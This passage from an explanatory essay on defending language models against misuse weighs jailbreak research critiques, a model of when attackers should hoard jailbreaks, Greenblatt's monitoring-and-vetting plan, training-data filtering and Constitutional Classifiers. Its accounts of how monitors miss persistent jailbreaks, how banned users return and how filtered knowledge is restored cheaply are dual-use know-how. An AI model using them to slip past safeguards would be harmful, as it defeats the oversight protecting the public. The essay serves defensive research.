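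This criticism supports the premise that robustness is slow, but it also complicates the case for building early. The lead-time example assumes that each year of work brings the defense closer. If researchers can't tell good defenses from bad ones, three years of work may produce much less than three years of progress.

### Objections to the warning

Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views, one of which is that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. They don't really refute this, but their closing discussion partly answers it by arguing that people who can't solve small, well-defined problems have little hope of solving large, vague ones.

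Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to defend against than attacks on image classifiers. A classifier must label guacamole "guacamole" but never give a cat that label, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. One reply is that the same knowledge can come out in many forms, including harmless-looking pieces. Some newer defenses look for signs of bad behavior in a model's internal state, but later attacks beat similar detectors for image classifiers.

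It might also be enough to surround the model with so many safeguards that failures become rare. Rando and colleagues accept that this has clearly protected users, but they worry that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret systems, and that the apparent safety may therefore come with less understanding.

The last objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. The paper accepts that this may be generally true, but it distinguishes the average attack from the worst one and says that defenders have barely improved against the worst. Judging safeguards by the worst attack is demanding, since one that fails against the best experts may still stop the person with basic scientific training in Anthropic's threat model, at least until one of those experts publishes the attack. The worst attack is the right one to worry about when the attackers are the well-funded teams in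 Anthropic's higher threshold.

None of these authors calls robustness unimportant. Rando and colleagues think it is worth demonstrating real weaknesses when the possible harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can measure that harm exactly. For scientific work, they want narrower problems on which people can measure progress and build on one another's results. Schwinn and colleagues would test one type of harm at a time, because a single score that mixes copyright with toxicity partly measures what each developer chose to forbid. They also want more research on open models, which other teams can examine, and promised to revisit their arguments after a year or more.

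### Too many jailbreak papers

Rando had made a narrower complaint in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (April 2025), which criticized papers for improving known attacks by only a few percent. He compared the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for slightly better scores. He noted that researchers still test defenses with an early automated attack instead of its many successors, and took this as a sign that the improvements matter little.

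Rando's model of a healthier field is research on buffer overflows, a software flaw that lets an attacker write data beyond the memory set aside for it. After an early article explained the flaw, the influential papers introduced fundamentally new ways to exploit it or protections against it. Researchers didn't write hundreds of papers on minor variations. Rando wants jailbreak researchers to do the same, by attacking defenses claimed to be robust or by studying new kinds of system, such as agents. He thinks they should not work on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason.

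The version on ICLR Blogposts includes three replies from colleagues. One was that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help. Rando agreed, though he still thought self-examination was useful. Another was that robustness might really be improving. Rando accepted that systems had become more robust in practice, but he attributed most of the improvement to closed products with many components and noted that every system had been broken in some way.

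The remaining reply was that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that might lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed, though he would rather see those people work on more promising problems. This reply bears most directly on when to start this work, because a student who spends a year on a forgettable attack may later use that experience to run a company's red team, even though the paper itself is useless.

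### Attackers who save their jailbreaks

In *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, Davis Brown, the first author of the work on covert misuse, also considers when an attacker who has found a strong jailbreak should use it. The attacker can use it now or save it for a better model. By then the developer may have fixed it, but if it still works, the attacker will get more help from the better model.

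His calculation needs two numbers. The half-life, *h*, is the number of months in which the chance that the jailbreak still works falls by half, so after a delay of Δ months that chance is 2^(−Δ/*h*). The doubling time, *τ*, is the number of months that models take to double in capability. Brown assumes that each doubling adds one unit to the value of a working jailbreak. It is worth 1 now, 2 after *τ* months and 3 after 2*τ* months, or 1 + Δ/*τ* in general. The expected value of waiting is the product of the two:

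U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*).

Waiting slightly longer raises the value of a working jailbreak at a proportional rate of 1/(*τ* + Δ) per month. It lowers the chance that the jailbreak works at a rate of ln 2/*h* per month, where ln 2 is about 0.69. The attacker should wait for as long as the gain exceeds the loss. The two are equal when *τ* + Δ = *h*/ln 2, which gives the best delay:

Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or zero if that is negative.

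Brown sets *τ* at 4.3 months. The table applies his formula to four half-lives.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value (using it now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | almost none | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

If a jailbreak's half-life is below about three months, the attacker should use it at once. At six months, waiting is slightly better. The incentive to wait becomes strong only when jailbreaks survive for a year or more. Brown mentions an estimate that unknown flaws in ordinary software last about five years before someone discovers and discloses them. If a jailbreak lasted that long, the best wait under the formula would be nearly seven years, but no one should trust the formula anywhere near that far ahead.

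The doubling time comes from METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of the tasks that an agent completes about half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure is a better guide to hacking than to laboratory work. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In an update, METR (2026) also reported that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included, and that task length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 on its original set. If *τ* is seven months, the best delay for a jailbreak with a six-month half-life falls from 4.4 months to 1.7.

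Brown also assumes that attackers plan ahead. He thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, though he offers no direct evidence. He also assumes that developers improve their safeguards after learning of attacks, but admits this may be false for some models. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. By contrast, Hall's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026) counted 130 catalogued jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor and 11 on Fable 5, where the test was cut short. Jailbreak half-lives probably vary widely between companies, and a secret jailbreak may well outlast one already catalogued.

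Brown concedes that value may not grow in a straight line, and for weapons it probably doesn't. If a model provides no uplift, a jailbreak for it isn't worth anything to a weapon-maker yet, whatever its half-life. If serious uplift arrives in two years, a jailbreak found today has a 25 percent chance of still working then with a half-life of twelve months, and about a 6 percent chance with a half-life of six months.

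This gives skeptics considerable support. If the best attackers are holding back, the attacks that developers see and train against during the low-stakes period are weaker than the ones to come. Brown adds that many people with the skills to build strong jailbreaks have not started building them. A defense could look excellent for years and then fail soon after the release of the first model worth attacking.

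But defenders can shorten the half-life. If a developer reduces it from 12 months to six, the attacker's best delay falls from 13 months to about four, and most of the reward for waiting disappears. At three months, a rational attacker uses the jailbreak immediately, on a weaker model, where the developer has a chance to notice and learn from it. The developer can't observe an unused jailbreak, though, so it has to shorten the jailbreak's life by finding the same weakness independently or by changing the system enough to break attacks it has never seen.

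The skeptics' arguments are also in some tension with each other. If each new model fails in different ways from the last, a hoarded jailbreak will often stop working before its owner can use it. If jailbreaks do keep working on new models, the weaknesses behind them must persist too, so defenders can learn something about future models by studying current ones.

### What may outlast a particular filter

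Defenders can accept that many of today's filters and fixes will be obsolete in three years and still point out that they are also training staff, developing ways to test models, setting up systems that produce training data and opening channels for reporting jailbreaks.

Testing methods are perhaps the clearest example. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) systematically combines popular jailbreak techniques, which lets testers try thousands of prompts quickly. It says the method could scale to millions of prompts and supply data for building safeguards. Testers can rerun the whole set on each new model, which makes sense because Chang and colleagues found that a new training run changes which attacks work best. Rerunning the set should catch an old public jailbreak that a developer never fixed, but it is much less likely to find one that a skilled group has kept secret.

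Anthropic's system for producing classifier data has a similar advantage. The company writes rules describing what is allowed and forbidden, and a language model generates training examples from them. When the threat changes, Anthropic can revise the rules and generate new examples, which it says lets it adapt rapidly. It would still have to retrain the classifier, but it could reuse the process. However, this doesn't solve the problem of poor stand-ins, because if the rules describe the wrong harms, the training examples will too.

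Experience also carries over from one model to the next. By the end of 2025, Davies's team had spent two years attacking systems from most of the leading developers, including ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers, and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix what it found. A company can't quickly hire people with this experience if few people have it.

Channels for reporting jailbreaks depend even less on any particular model. In July 2026, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to receive reports of suspected jailbreaks that could get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. The program's draft severity scale rates jailbreaks by how much they offer beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they work on, how much effort they take to turn into an attack and how easily an attacker could obtain them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026),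 from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a permanent US government process. Officials would receive reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other companies' models and decide how strongly to respond. They would also meet developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

A group hoarding a jailbreak won't report it, but someone else may find the same one and report it, which is one of the ways Brown expects jailbreaks to stop working. CNAS made its proposal after officials had forced Fable 5 offline without an agreed method for judging how serious its jailbreak was. Two weeks later, the government and Anthropic still disagreed about the jailbreak's severity.

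## The case for monitoring, vetting and data removal instead

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks a company can prevent catastrophic misuse even if its models stay about as easy to jailbreak as those of 2023. He argued this in a comment on O'Gara's post that year and expanded the argument in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which Redwood published in January 2024. He agrees with O'Gara that robustness has improved slowly. But a company that serves its model over the internet can check who its customers are, monitor what they ask and ban those who misuse it. It can also choose what the model learns. If these measures are enough, it matters much less whether today's jailbreak defenses will work on future models.

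### A plan that tolerates jailbreaks

Greenblatt and Anthropic have much the same attacker in mind, a small team of non-experts who need many hours of advice to make a biological weapon. Anthropic assumes dozens of queries (messages to the model), while Greenblatt guesses at least hundreds and possibly thousands.

Under his plan, the company leaves the riskiest biology, mainly virology and synthetic biology, out of the training data and checks that the resulting model is weak in the subject. If no customer needs help with biology, the company can stop there. Otherwise, it trains a copy on the biology it left out and offers the copy as a separate service. Customers of that service must submit something like a passport, which makes it hard to open a second account and lets prosecutors identify the customer. They also pay perhaps five times the usual price, which covers the cost of monitoring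 them and encourages them to use the ordinary model when it is good enough.

Several AI monitors then score each exchange for signs of bioterrorism or jailbreaking. Greenblatt wants the monitors to differ. One might run on a weaker model, another might see only the answers, and others might get a paraphrase or a text with random parts missing. A monitor that sees less is normally less effective, but an attacker will also find it harder to write a message that fools all the monitors. Specialists read the most suspicious exchanges, up to about 1 percent of the total. If they find an attempt at bioterrorism, the company bans the user and reports them to the FBI. An attempted jailbreak is also grounds for a permanent ban.

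Hacking needs a different version of the plan, because a company probably can't keep its main model from being capable of cybercrime. But Greenblatt thinks AI would mostly make hacking cheaper, so the damage depends on the volume of criminal use. He suggests a company could keep the damage below $100 million by limiting criminal queries to fewer than about 100,000. A monitor might therefore be good enough even if it misses thousands of these queries, while missing a few hundred queries about biology might not be acceptable.

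### The odds of catching an attacker

Greenblatt's case for weak monitors rests on a short calculation. Suppose specialists can read the most suspicious 0.1 percent of exchanges, a weapon takes 100 queries, and each harmful query has only a 5 percent chance of reaching a specialist. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of queries, the company catches the attacker with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4 percent.

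An ordinary filter that missed 95 percent of harmful requests would be nearly useless. Monitors with the same miss rate would still let the company catch half of such attackers by their fourteenth query, because it needs to detect only one of an attacker's requests.

The result depends heavily on how many queries an attacker needs. If ten good answers are enough, the company catches only 40 percent of attackers. Greenblatt says that between one and 30 queries might be dangerous if the model supplies an excellent idea or points to exactly the right source. He doubts that this would help much with bioterrorism, but admits that it might be the source of the disagreement. In the discussion under his post, he also accepted that a handful of answers could be dangerous once models are better than human experts, though he thought AI might already have transformed the world by then.

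The formula also assumes that each query has an independent chance of detection. But an attacker with a good jailbreak will probably use it on every query, and if the monitors miss it once, they may miss it every time. Suppose one attacker in five has a jailbreak that the monitors always miss, while the other four face the usual 5 percent chance of detection per query.

| Queries needed | Share of attackers caught if all face a 5% chance per query | Share caught if one in five is invisible to the monitors |
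|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 32% |
| 30 | 79% | 63% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 79.5% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 80% |

At least 20 percent of attackers now succeed, no matter how many queries they need. In the extreme case, the monitors flag every query from one attacker in 20 and none from the rest. Their average detection rate is still 5 percent, but they catch only 5 percent of attackers. A company that measures only the average therefore can't tell whether it will catch almost all attackers or almost none.

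Greenblatt's varied monitors help with this problem, since a message that gets past one version may not get past the next. His proposed test also rightly measures the chance of catching an attacker. A team of biologists and language model experts would try to complete about 50 different bioterrorism queries, and the plan would pass only if the company was very likely to catch the team along the way.

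He also considers what happens if more than 200 people try. At 99.4 percent, about one of them would succeed. He suggests that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempted weapon-making with the company's models, the company should shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable. That rule works well if the company catches nearly everyone, but if it misses one attacker in five, another has probably got through by the time the FBI opens its fourth investigation.

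### O'Gara's reply

O'Gara liked the plan, especially the identity checks, the human review and the separate biology model. But he pointed out that it still relies on automated monitors, so if attackers can fool them, the plan will cost more or catch fewer people. The plan could do without robust monitors only if people read every query, and O'Gara estimated what that would cost.

O'Gara assumed that a ChatGPT subscriber who pays $20 a month sends ten queries a day, and that a reviewer needs 15 seconds to read each one. Reviewing that subscriber's queries would cost $6.25 a month if reviewers earned $5 an hour, and $18.75, almost the whole subscription, if they earned $15. Reviewing three trillion searches a year, about the number Google Search handles, would cost $30 billion at one cent each, or about two-thirds of his estimate of the profits from search. He thought a cautious company might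 pay this but most would resist.

Automated monitors could cut the cost by 99 percent if they could safely discard 99 percent of queries. O'Gara doubted this, because published attacks on detectors often had success rates of 50 percent or even 100 percent.

Greenblatt replied that a detector could fail 95 percent of the time and still be good enough for his plan. He also expected attackers to do worse against hidden monitors than in the published experiments, where they could try repeatedly and learn from each failure. Under his plan, they would find out that they had failed only when the company banned them, so they would have little chance to practice.

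O'Gara agreed that the attackers in the paper he had cited could practice. He said others had done about as well against Claude, which had several layers of defense, but Claude's developer did not ban people for trying. Nobody had tested the plan's use of bans, which he expected to help a lot. He thought the monitors of the time could probably reach 5 percent, but he worried that new kinds of attack, particularly ones using images, might make detection harder. Greenblatt accepted that better robustness would help considerably. By the end they disagreed mainly about whether the plan could work without it.

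Anthropic's 2025 jailbreaking contest lends some support to Greenblatt's argument. According to Anthropic, contestants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automatic grader to answer the sixth of the eight forbidden questions. If each round had carried a 5 percent risk of a ban, about 87 percent would have lost their accounts before finishing that question. But a patient attacker can practice on another system. Greenblatt would let his test team build a copy of the monitoring system from open models and look for attacks that also work on the real one. Attackers also learn that an attempt failed when a filter blocks it immediately, so a company that uses such filters loses some of the secrecy Greenblatt's plan depends on.

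Human review is also still expensive at Greenblatt's rates. If a biology service received a million queries a day, specialists would have to read 1,000 of them. At ten minutes each, that would take about 20 full-time specialists, and nearly everything they read would be innocent.

### What companies have built

Companies have since built much of what Greenblatt described, usually alongside filters. In 2025, Anthropic backed up its live filters with offline monitoring, which reviews conversations afterwards. It also offered bounties of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks that could help with CBRN weapons, and calculated that a skilled tester who spent 50 hours on a first-rate jailbreak would earn $520 an hour. It planned to estimate *p* by running its monitors on the bounty hunters' traffic and measuring how often the monitors detected a successful attack. It also hired contractors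 to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.

OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can get in the way of beneficial research, and it has separate services for vetted biologists. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its products after considering factors including their biosafety and security controls. In May 2026, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced that OpenAI was extending access to another model, GPT-Rosalind, to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefense and public health.

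Identity checks vary in how much they establish. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a subscription plan for which the head of a university or nonprofit laboratory must complete a verification form. That person can then add the laboratory's other researchers, so Anthropic relies on one verified scientist to vouch for the rest. Governments have also begun to vet customers. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the Trump administration, because of concerns about cyberattacks. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

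Banning accounts for misuse is now routine. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to analyze. Monitoring therefore finds a lot of misuse, though we can't tell from this count how much it misses.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives a better idea of how well bans work. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology that could also serve a weapons program. Anthropic does not say that any of the scientists intended harm.

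In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised the traffic, and alerted other AI companies and the authorities. The platform's operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. They also changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

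Greenblatt's calculation looks much worse if a banned user can return. An attacker who needs 100 queries, each with a 5 percent chance of detection, can expect about five bans. If each new account takes three days to set up, the bans add 15 days to a project that may last months. This is why Greenblatt wanted passport checks. The case shows that account bans are a poor substitute for identity checks, but it doesn't show that his full plan would fail, because the operator had only got around weaker checks.

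Resellers make monitoring harder too. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to write an entire grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. Signs of a weapons project would be harder to find in that account's history because all these customers' questions are mixed together. The platform in the earlier case also used a service with zero data retention, so the content of its conversations was not kept for later review.

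Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a dangerous virus. Under the assumptions in Greenblatt's example, the company would almost certainly have caught that person within the first 100 messages. But the researcher was using Anthropic's weakest models, which had lighter safeguards, so the case was not a fair test of Greenblatt's plan. Anthropic's filters had kept the work off its stronger models, and the company judged that the weakest ones had mostly helped with clerical tasks.

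The remaining two cases involved toxins, and Anthropic's classifiers let most of the work through. The company had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, but this was new research with plausible medical uses. Anthropic concluded that filters can't reliably detect an expert's intent, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted users. It still wants filters on the most dangerous material.

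Even careful vetting may not be enough. Several of these researchers had state support or worked in credible institutions, and checking their passports would not reveal what their employers would do with the results. The threat of an FBI investigation also does little to deter a government laboratory abroad. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Greenblatt's plan is better suited to stopping the small independent team he had in mind.

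### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Greenblatt says his approach does nothing for open models, whose users can't be monitored or banned. Removing dangerous text before training still helps with these models, because an attacker who has the weights can fine-tune away a model's refusals but has to teach it anything it never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dangerous biology. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

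The filter had two stages. The first checked each training document against a list of telltale terms that a language model had drawn up from about 24,000 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms passed, which cleared more than 90 percent of them with almost no computing power. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labeled by experts, then checked the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. It used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8 percent of the main training data.

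The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can easily score well on multiple-choice tests of this kind without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the original set, while random guessing should score 25 percent. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a format in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

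They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one small adjustment of the weights), but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text. The researchers compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models. This matters for open models because businesses often fine-tune them for innocent reasons.

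The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about the same topics, but this worked no better than filtering alone.

### The price of putting it back

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a fine-tuning run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in computing, and that anyone with the right data and skills could reverse the filtering for less than $100.

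Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually release these models openly and filter the training data as a safeguard. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering worked better on larger models. Without filtering, larger models were much better than smaller ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. With filtering, increasing model size produced only 36 percent of that improvement, but 99 percent of the improvement on other proteins.

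Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability. The most expensive recovery, on the largest model, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost between $47 and $79. It needed less than 0.5% as much data as the original training. The cost rose with model size, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters between the two largest models. If that continued, recovery on a model 100 times larger would cost less than $8,000. This is a long way to extrapolate from two models, but it suggests that computing costs alone won't stop a determined group.

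Data and expertise may be bigger obstacles. Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of finding and preparing the missing data. Most relevant protein sequences are public, but other kinds of data may be harder to get, and some attackers can't fine-tune a model at all. The filtered models also did not generalize from the viral families in their training data to the missing ones, so restricting access to dangerous data could make the safeguard more durable. The experiment measured how well the models predicted features of proteins, which falls short of the ability to cause harm.

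Filtering is therefore much harder to undo than refusal training, but it is far from permanent. It will protect more against a novice who downloads a model and asks it questions than against a group with a machine learning engineer.

### Deciding before training begins

A company can add classifiers to a finished model, but to filter the training data it would have to train the model again from scratch. It must therefore decide whether to filter before it can test what the model can do, so filtering has to come earlier than any other measure in Greenblatt's plan. A developer of open models has even more reason to decide in time, since it can't correct a failure to filter after release.

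Filtering the data is cheap, so the main drawback is that the model knows less biology. Greenblatt proposed training a second model for vetted users, but a company that wanted separate versions for virology, nuclear physics and other subjects might have to pay for several training runs.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get all the versions from a single training run. The method adds small modules, one for each sensitive subject, beside a large core. The virology module always learns from text about virology, while the core learns from it only part of the time. The company can later switch the module off for ordinary customers and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory.

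The researchers tried this on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module removed about as much ability as training a separate model on filtered data would have. Producing five versions this way takes a fifth as much compute as five separate training runs. In further tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, removal became more effective as the models grew. Maiwald and colleagues found the same for proteins.

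Removal isn't complete, however. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, the model with a topic's module switched off still did as well on that topic as an ordinary model 61 percent of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary one 65 percent of the way through. Stories on different topics share most of their language, and dangerous and harmless biology probably share some too. Roland and colleagues tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the ability. A thief who stole the full model would get the modules too, and a company would have to delete the sensitive ones before releasing the weights.

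### Documents the model can read

A model can still use information that was removed from its training data if that information appears in its context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The models trained on filtered data did well. Any user who can paste in a paper, or any agent that can search the web, can therefore get around part of the protection without changing the weights.

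Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, because it disrupts the model's use of dangerous text whatever its source. But all of the defenses failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with documents.

They argue that the weakness may matter less than it seems, since someone who can find the right document could read it themselves. That is true of an expert, but a novice may find the document and not understand it. A model that explains it and answers follow-up questions could then provide real uplift, even though it learned none of the facts in training.

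The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train one filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive documents only for trusted users. This would be a cheaper version of Greenblatt's separate biology service, and the company could cut off a user's access to the library at any time. It would still have to decide whom to trust, and an untrusted user could still supply their own documents.

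## How long jailbreak defenses have taken to mature

Greenblatt's plan still needs monitors, and attackers will try to fool them as they do filters. The time it takes to build a classifier that resists attack therefore matters to both his argument and O'Gara's. The lead-time example assumed three years. Researchers worked on image classifiers for much longer than that without solving the problem, but Anthropic published its first language-model classifiers in February 2025 and was using them to protect a commercial model by May.

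### Ten years of image classifiers

In about 2013, researchers first fooled image classifiers by making tiny changes to the pixels. Carlini's *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* shows an example in which a classifier labels a picture of a cat as guacamole with 99 percent confidence.

Defensive distillation, an early defense, trained a classifier on another classifier's probabilities instead of plain labels. Its inventors reported in 2015 that it cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95 percent to less than 0.5 percent. The next year, Carlini and David Wagner designed attacks specifically for it and succeeded every time.

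Distillation had mostly interfered with the attacker's calculation of which pixels to change, so the usual method returned almost nothing useful. The classifier could still make the same mistakes, and a different calculation revealed them. In 2018, Carlini, Wagner and Anish Athalye found that seven of nine defenses accepted at a leading conference gave a similar false sense of security. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

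Researchers kept making this kind of error. In his talk, Carlini broke a defense from a top computer security conference. The classifier normally got 92 percent of pictures right. The inventors' own attack raised that to almost 100 percent, so they should have realized that something was wrong with the attack. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5 percent.

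Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, has lasted much better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the best accuracy under attack rose steadily until 2020 and then barely moved for four years. By the time of Carlini's talk, researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the subject.

This record probably overstates how long a chatbot's defenses need. Carlini admits that his field may have set itself too hard a problem, since it gave the attacker full access to the model and let them alter any pixel. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot can't see its weights and may lose their account for trying. He also grants that text gives an attacker far fewer options than an image does. But he can tell within two days whether an image defense works, and he doubts that anyone can do that for a language model. A developer could therefore build a good defense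 fairly quickly but take much longer to confirm that it works.

### Circuit breakers and rapid response

Andy Zou and colleagues proposed one of the best-known early defenses for language models in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (June 2024). The method disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, which any successful jailbreak has to produce, so the developer doesn't have to predict how an attacker will word a request.

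About a month later, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler reported attacks that beat circuit breakers every time. Their attacks altered the numbers that stand for words inside the model, which requires access to the weights, so they don't threaten a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers. In August, however, Nathaniel Li and colleagues reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that people had beaten several recent defenses, including circuit breakers, through ordinary conversation. They succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against some of them. Automated attacks on the same defenses had succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. Others had thus shown in less than three months that circuit breaking wasn't enough alone, though it has remained useful as one layer among several, as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with filtered training data.

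In November 2024, Alwin Peng and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Anthropic's classifiers, suggested in *Rapid Response* that developers instead accept that some jailbreaks will work, watch for new ones and block each kind soon after it appears. A language model writes many variations on each new jailbreak, and the developer retrains a filter on them. Given one example of each jailbreak strategy, their best method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks that differed from the examples by a factor of more than 15.

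If the goal is to repair a defense as people break it, the defense can be useful long before it is unbreakable, and the developer can measure progress by how fast it finds and fixes each new jailbreak. This approach can't help against a jailbreak that someone has found but not yet used, or stop the first person who uses a new one.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented defense of this kind in commercial use. The first generation worked as follows.

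1. Anthropic writes its rules in ordinary language and calls them a constitution. They allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas.
2. Claude writes sample requests and replies from the rules, both harmless and harmful. Anthropic then has many of them translated into other languages or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Anthropic trains one classifier to judge requests and another to judge replies. It adds harmless questions from a contractor to the training data to reduce over-refusal.
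4. In use, the input classifier checks each request, and the output classifier rescores the reply with each new token, stopping it if the score gets too high.

Scoring each token as the model generates it lets the customer start reading immediately. But the classifier then has to judge unfinished text, and a dangerous answer may begin with the same words as a chemistry lesson.

### A clean record and a public contest

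Anthropic tested a prototype by offering outsiders up to $15,000 to break it. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. They had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, and nobody did. But the prototype refused too often, and it used so much computing power that Anthropic doubted it was practical to deploy.

A more usable version followed, and its classifiers cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which was within the range of chance. Running Claude with the classifiers took 23.7 percent more computing power than running it without them.

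The history of defensive distillation is a good reason not to read too much into the 4.4 percent. That figure was measured against a fixed set of attacks, and distillation looked even better on that kind of test. Some of Anthropic's prompts were designed to get around classifiers, but the test did not include people who could change their approach after a failure.

In February 2025, 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours on a public contest to jailbreak a model into answering eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five of the contest's seven days. Four entrants eventually did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Another was a borderline case, because the entrant had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the attack for some of the other questions.

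The contest was easier than a real attack, partly because entrants had an automatic grader. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so it could not use rapid response against the attacks it saw. Still, one success among 339 serious entrants can defeat a defense if the winner shares the method. The contest suggests that the classifiers would have stopped nearly any individual, but probably would not have held up for long against a large crowd.

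### The second generation

Anthropic kept attacking its own system and found that it could miss exchanges that were harmful only when the request and reply were read together, because a separate classifier checked each one. The attacks that exploited this often made the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74 percent to 32 and 49 percent. But because those two scores differed, the company expected that attackers could find versions that reduced the model's ability less.

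Anthropic developed the replacement, which it described in January 2026, in three steps. It first used a single classifier that reads the reply alongside the request. This worked better but took 50% more compute to run, because a larger model had to read every reply.

The next step was to screen all traffic with a small classifier that took little compute and pass about 10 percent of it to a larger one. The small classifier could be set to flag questions more readily, because a harmless question it flagged got a closer check instead of a refusal.

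Finally, Anthropic replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the internal state of the model it is guarding. At each token, the probe multiplies the model's internal numbers, **a**, by a set of learned weights, **w**, adds a constant, *b*, and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1:

*p*(harmful) = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

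The model already calculates **a** to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

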